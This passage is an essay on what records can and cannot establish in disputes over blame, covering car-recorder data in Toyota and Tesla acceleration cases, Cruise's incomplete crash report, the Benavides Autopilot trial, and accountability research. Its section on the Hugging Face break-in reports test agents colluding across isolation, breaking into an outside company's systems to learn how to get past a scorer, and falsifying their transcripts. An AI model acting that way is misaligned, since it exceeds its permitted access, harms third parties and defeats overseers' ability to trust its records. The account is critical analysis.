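In 29 of the last 39 cases, the recorder showed no braking, and in another six it showed braking only in the final second or at the moment of impact. In 35 of the 39, the pressure on the accelerator stayed constant or increased. The data can't show whether these drivers were lying or mistaken. Someone who means to brake but hits the accelerator, then pushes harder as the car surges, may well remember braking with all her strength.

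Recorder data can be disputed because a recorder stores what a sensor registered, which may differ from what the driver's foot did. If the brake-light switch had failed, the recorder would show no braking however hard the driver pressed the pedal. In the floor-mat case, the recorder showed the brake on and the accelerator far down throughout, but the data could not show whether a shoe or a mat was pressing the accelerator. Inspectors identified the mat by examining the car.

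Some people disputed the recorders' output, so NHTSA tested the recorders on a track with separate instruments and compared each reading with the physical evidence from the crash. It also asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic fault. They found that two particular faults together could in theory open the throttle, but they found no sign that this had happened on the road. NHTSA's conclusion is much more likely than the 29 drivers' accounts, which would require one fault to have opened the throttle while another hid the braking, and the brakes to have failed as well.

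The recorder findings apply only to crashes like those inspected, because the inspectors chose recent incidents with readable recorders rather than a random sample. NHTSA attributed the rarer long runaways at high speed to trapped pedals. Toyota had by then recalled more than seven million vehicles for trapped or sticking pedals, and in 2014 it admitted misleading customers about those two defects and paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case. The recorder data contradicted many drivers' accounts but did not show that Toyota's own account was reliable. The regulator's findings also did not bind juries, and in 2013 jurors in Oklahoma held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified about flaws in the throttle system.

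NHTSA faced the same dispute again when a petitioner asked for a Tesla recall, citing 232 complaints of sudden acceleration. For its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and had recorder data, Tesla's own logs or video for 118. In the sudden-acceleration crashes it could check, 90 per cent of drivers did not brake and the other 10 per cent braked less than a second before impact. In 97 per cent of these crashes, the accelerator was at least 85 per cent of the way down. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal and denied the petition.

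In one of these crashes, a driver said that her car had stopped in front of her garage and that she was waiting for the door to open when the car shot forward into a stone wall. Video from the car showed that it never stopped and that the door stayed closed. The car's log showed that the accelerator went from zero to 88 per cent in about a second and that the brake came on roughly 0.4 seconds before impact. But the event data recorder did not register the braking, so anyone with only that record would have concluded that she never braked.

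NHTSA discovered the omission because it had two records of the same seconds. It found no other such omission among the cases it reviewed, but reports from several Model 3 recorders gave acceleration with the wrong sign, so a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing. Tesla supplied both the cars and the logs, so the two records are less independent than they seem. The video is a better check because viewers can see whether the car stopped.

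None of this explains why people press the wrong pedal. About half of the Tesla crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car, which suggests that unfamiliar controls may have contributed. A later petitioner made that argument. According to *Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition Denied*, the petition covered 1.6 million vehicles, and the petitioner blamed the differences between Tesla's controls and those of petrol cars rather than the alleged electronic defects. NHTSA denied this petition too in 2026, finding no safety defect. Both sides accepted that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, but they disagreed about how much a designer must do to prevent a predictable mistake.

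### A report that left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging, which the car's video showed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's meetings with regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to play the video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they did not describe the dragging aloud.

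The video established what the Cruise car did, but not what officials had seen in their meetings with the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the car dragging a pedestrian, while Cruise said it had played the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

Investigators also read the employees' messages, which are about the closest thing an organisation has to a record of intentions. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards them. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors that included a $500,000 fine, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A company may admit something to avoid a trial, and a law firm may be reluctant to find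 bad faith in a company that pays it. Even with plentiful records, people reached different views of what the staff meant to do.

The deployer here was also the developer, and nobody was driving, so it had no separate developer or user to blame. It could protect itself only by leaving facts out of its report. The case fits the prediction that organisations under-report their own failures, even when they hold a video that contradicts the report and others are likely to ask for it.

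### Crash data that had gone missing

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

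According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, McGee admitted against his own interests that he had been looking down, reaching for the phone and speeding. A record overturned Tesla's account rather than his. For years, the company told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the "collision snapshot", the data showing what the car's cameras had detected.

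In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened to the car's snapshot of data from the crash. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, received a confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. In October 2024, a hacker working for the victims' lawyers found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

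Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied any impropriety. The victims' lawyers called it deliberate. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay for recovering it. The digital trail showed when the snapshot arrived but not why nobody produced it.

Both sides then used the recovered data at trial. It showed that the car detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 miles per hour left 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims can be true, because an attentive driver would have been looking far beyond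 170 feet, and a warning might have made an inattentive one look up.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. According to a news article, *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla owed $42.57 million in compensation, which is 33 per cent of $129 million, and another $200 million in punitive damages. The division of fault therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed, and the rest depended on how badly the jury thought the company had behaved. Thadani and Siddiqui quote a person familiar with the company's thinking who believed that the dispute over the missing data had probably affected the verdict significantly, which would mean that the data hurt Tesla partly because of how it came to light.

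Unlike the onlookers Elish describes in her work on moral crumple zones, these jurors held the company at least partly responsible, perhaps because they had spent three weeks hearing about what it had built.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The briefs hardly dispute what happened on the road. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects to the standard used to judge the car, and the collision snapshot has no bearing on its arguments. The victims had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that Florida law judges a 2019 car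 by what was possible in 2019, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for obstacles beside the road would have caused false alarms and other collisions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Early public accounts mostly described the agents as cheats looking for the answers to the test.

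OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

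Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Many had already found that their tasks were impossible as set. They had also worked out what a correct answer would look like, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They were trying to learn how to get past that check, which OpenAI had not included.

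The agents' reasoning and messages are stronger evidence of motive than a confession afterwards, because the agents wrote them before and during the attack and their actions fit what they wrote. The reasoning was also unflattering, since agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined it to help the others. It may still leave out their actual motives.

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 96 contained entries that the agent had falsified. The falsifications that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful one would be hard to find. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the point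 of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

Even if their account of the agents is right in every detail, it would not establish how much of the blame belongs to people at OpenAI, because the agreed questions excluded the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's response. A good argument that the failure was human could be built on the same report. People set impossible tasks, ran the agents on a shared system not designed to keep them apart, and switched off some of the usual protections for the test. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and that a model first gained administrator access to the shared system on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack.

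California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Foreseeability depends on what staff at OpenAI knew in May and June and what a careful company would have done about it. The agents' transcripts can't show what staff knew, though the company's internal messages might. Judging what a careful company would have done requires a standard for testing dangerous AI agents, which a court may have to set. Either side could use METR's finding about motive: OpenAI could argue that nobody expected so strange a project, and California could argue that agents with impossible tasks will predictably attack the scoring.

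### How the same recording leads to different judgements

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court, like Cruise's staff, thought a video needed no explanation. The footage showed a police chase that ended when an officer rammed the fleeing car, leaving its driver paralysed. Eight of the nine justices thought no reasonable juror could watch it and side with the driver. For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the footage to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but Black, poorer and more liberal viewers were more likely to side with the driver.

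Those groups may have had different experiences of the police, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of loyalty. Kahan and colleagues came closer in *They Saw a Protest* (2012). They showed 202 people the same film of a demonstration. They told half that the protesters opposed abortion and the other half that they opposed the military's ban on openly gay recruits. Viewers who sympathised with the supposed cause were less likely to see protesters blocking and threatening people. A developer's engineer and a loan officer's union representative might read the same log just as differently, and both might be sincere.

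Knowing how things turned out also changes how people read a record. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been harmed. Different reviewers read about the same treatment, but with either a temporary or a permanent injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28.

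Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found that knowing the outcome changes how much care people think was required. Participants judged whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who had not heard of any flood, 24 per cent thought it should. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to pay, and telling them to guard against hindsight made no real difference. Courts judging OpenAI or Tesla face this problem, as does anyone who reviews a bank's rejected loan after learning that the business was sound. A reviewer could reduce it by asking a second person to judge the file without knowing the outcome.

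A camera's position also affects how viewers judge what it records. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues found in a long series of experiments that a confession looked more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect than when it showed suspect and interrogator equally. The effect held for experienced judges and police officers too. *Body Camera Footage Leads to Lower Judgments of Intent than Dash Camera Footage* (2019), by Turner, Caruso and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 2,119 people. Viewers judged an officer's actions to be less intentional when they watched body camera footage than when they watched dash camera footage, probably because they saw less of the officer. A Tesla's forward camera likewise leaves out the driver. An AI system's log often shows mostly the AI's part, with pages of its output and a single line for the user's click.

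Slowing a recording down makes actions look more deliberate. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, used real footage of a killing during a robbery and of violent tackles in American football. People who watched in slow motion saw more intention, partly because they felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had really passed. Showing the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it.

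Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with event logs, but there is clearly a risk that reviewers will misjudge how long a person had to decide. A reviewer may spend an hour on the entries for a loan decision that took four minutes, and the jury in the Benavides trial spent three weeks on events that lasted a few seconds. Replaying the loan officer's screen at its original speed, with the other files waiting, would give a fairer idea of how much time she had.

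### Whether expecting a check makes people more accurate

Records might do more good before a dispute than during one, if people give more honest accounts when they expect a check. Some evidence for this comes from Barry Schlenker's *Self-Presentation* (1975), in which people described themselves to others before a test. Those who believed their results would stay secret described themselves favourably whatever they expected to score, while those who believed the others would see the results kept their claims close to what they expected to achieve.

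In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked people to grade their own essays. Participants gave themselves lower grades if they expected to have to justify the grade to someone else, apparently because they thought more about the essay's weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues found a similar effect when opponents in a lawsuit listed the weaknesses of their own cases. But a lower grade is not necessarily more accurate, and an employee who fears her manager may accept blame that belongs to the software.

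Taxes provide stronger evidence, because people have real money at stake. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with Denmark's tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Those randomly chosen to receive a letter warning of an audit then declared more of the income that only they could report. The letters made little difference to declarations of income that employers and banks had already reported, because hardly anyone was hiding it. Having an independent record seems to have worked better than threatening an audit. However, there is seldom a correct answer for how much blame someone deserves, as there is for the amounts on a tax return.

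Checking accounts against records can also shift the bias to things the records don't cover. In *When Self-Presentation Is Constrained by the Target's Knowledge* (1978), Baumeister and Jones found that people did not contradict unflattering information their audience already had, but compensated by describing themselves more favourably on other traits. An officer who knows that the log records her reading time will probably report it correctly, but she can still say she was thinking hard throughout.

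Lerner and Tetlock reviewed several decades of research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of checking make people think more carefully. Checking helps most when people learn of it before they decide, don't know what the checker wants to hear, and expect to be asked how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. People who learn of the check only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did. A bank meets none of these three conditions if it announces a review after a loan fails and has it led by a manager who already blames the loan officers.

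People can make better decisions with automated aids when they know beforehand that they will be held accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had people perform a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those who would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report. No experiment has tested whether users divide credit and blame more accurately when they know that someone will read their AI transcripts.

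The agents in the Hugging Face case also expected a check, so they tried to falsify the record. People do this too if they have access to the record, but the Danish taxpayers could not edit what their employers had reported.

### Where the records ran out

Across these disputes, the records were strongest on what happened and in what order:

| Dispute | What the records established | What stayed in dispute |
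|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Tesla acceleration | In most of the crashes checked, the accelerator was down and the driver braked late or not at all | Whether the design made the mistake likely |
| Cruise | The car dragged the pedestrian, and staff knew before they reported | Whether staff meant to mislead, and what officials saw |
| Benavides | What the car detected, and when Tesla received the data | Why the data went missing, and what a 2019 car should have done |
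| Hugging Face | Which agents took part, and what they wrote as they did | How the behaviour arose, and what precautions OpenAI owed |

Records were less useful for establishing attention and intent. McGee himself gave the clearest evidence that he was not watching the road. Messages and reasoning helped with motive in the Cruise and Hugging Face cases, but only because people and agents had written down their thoughts, and readers still had to decide how far to believe what they wrote.

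In each dispute, the standard of care came from outside the records, from a regulator's definition of a defect, a Florida statute or a jury. A driver-facing camera, which the Model S lacked, would have shown where McGee was looking, but the jury would still have had to decide whether Tesla should have fitted one in 2019.
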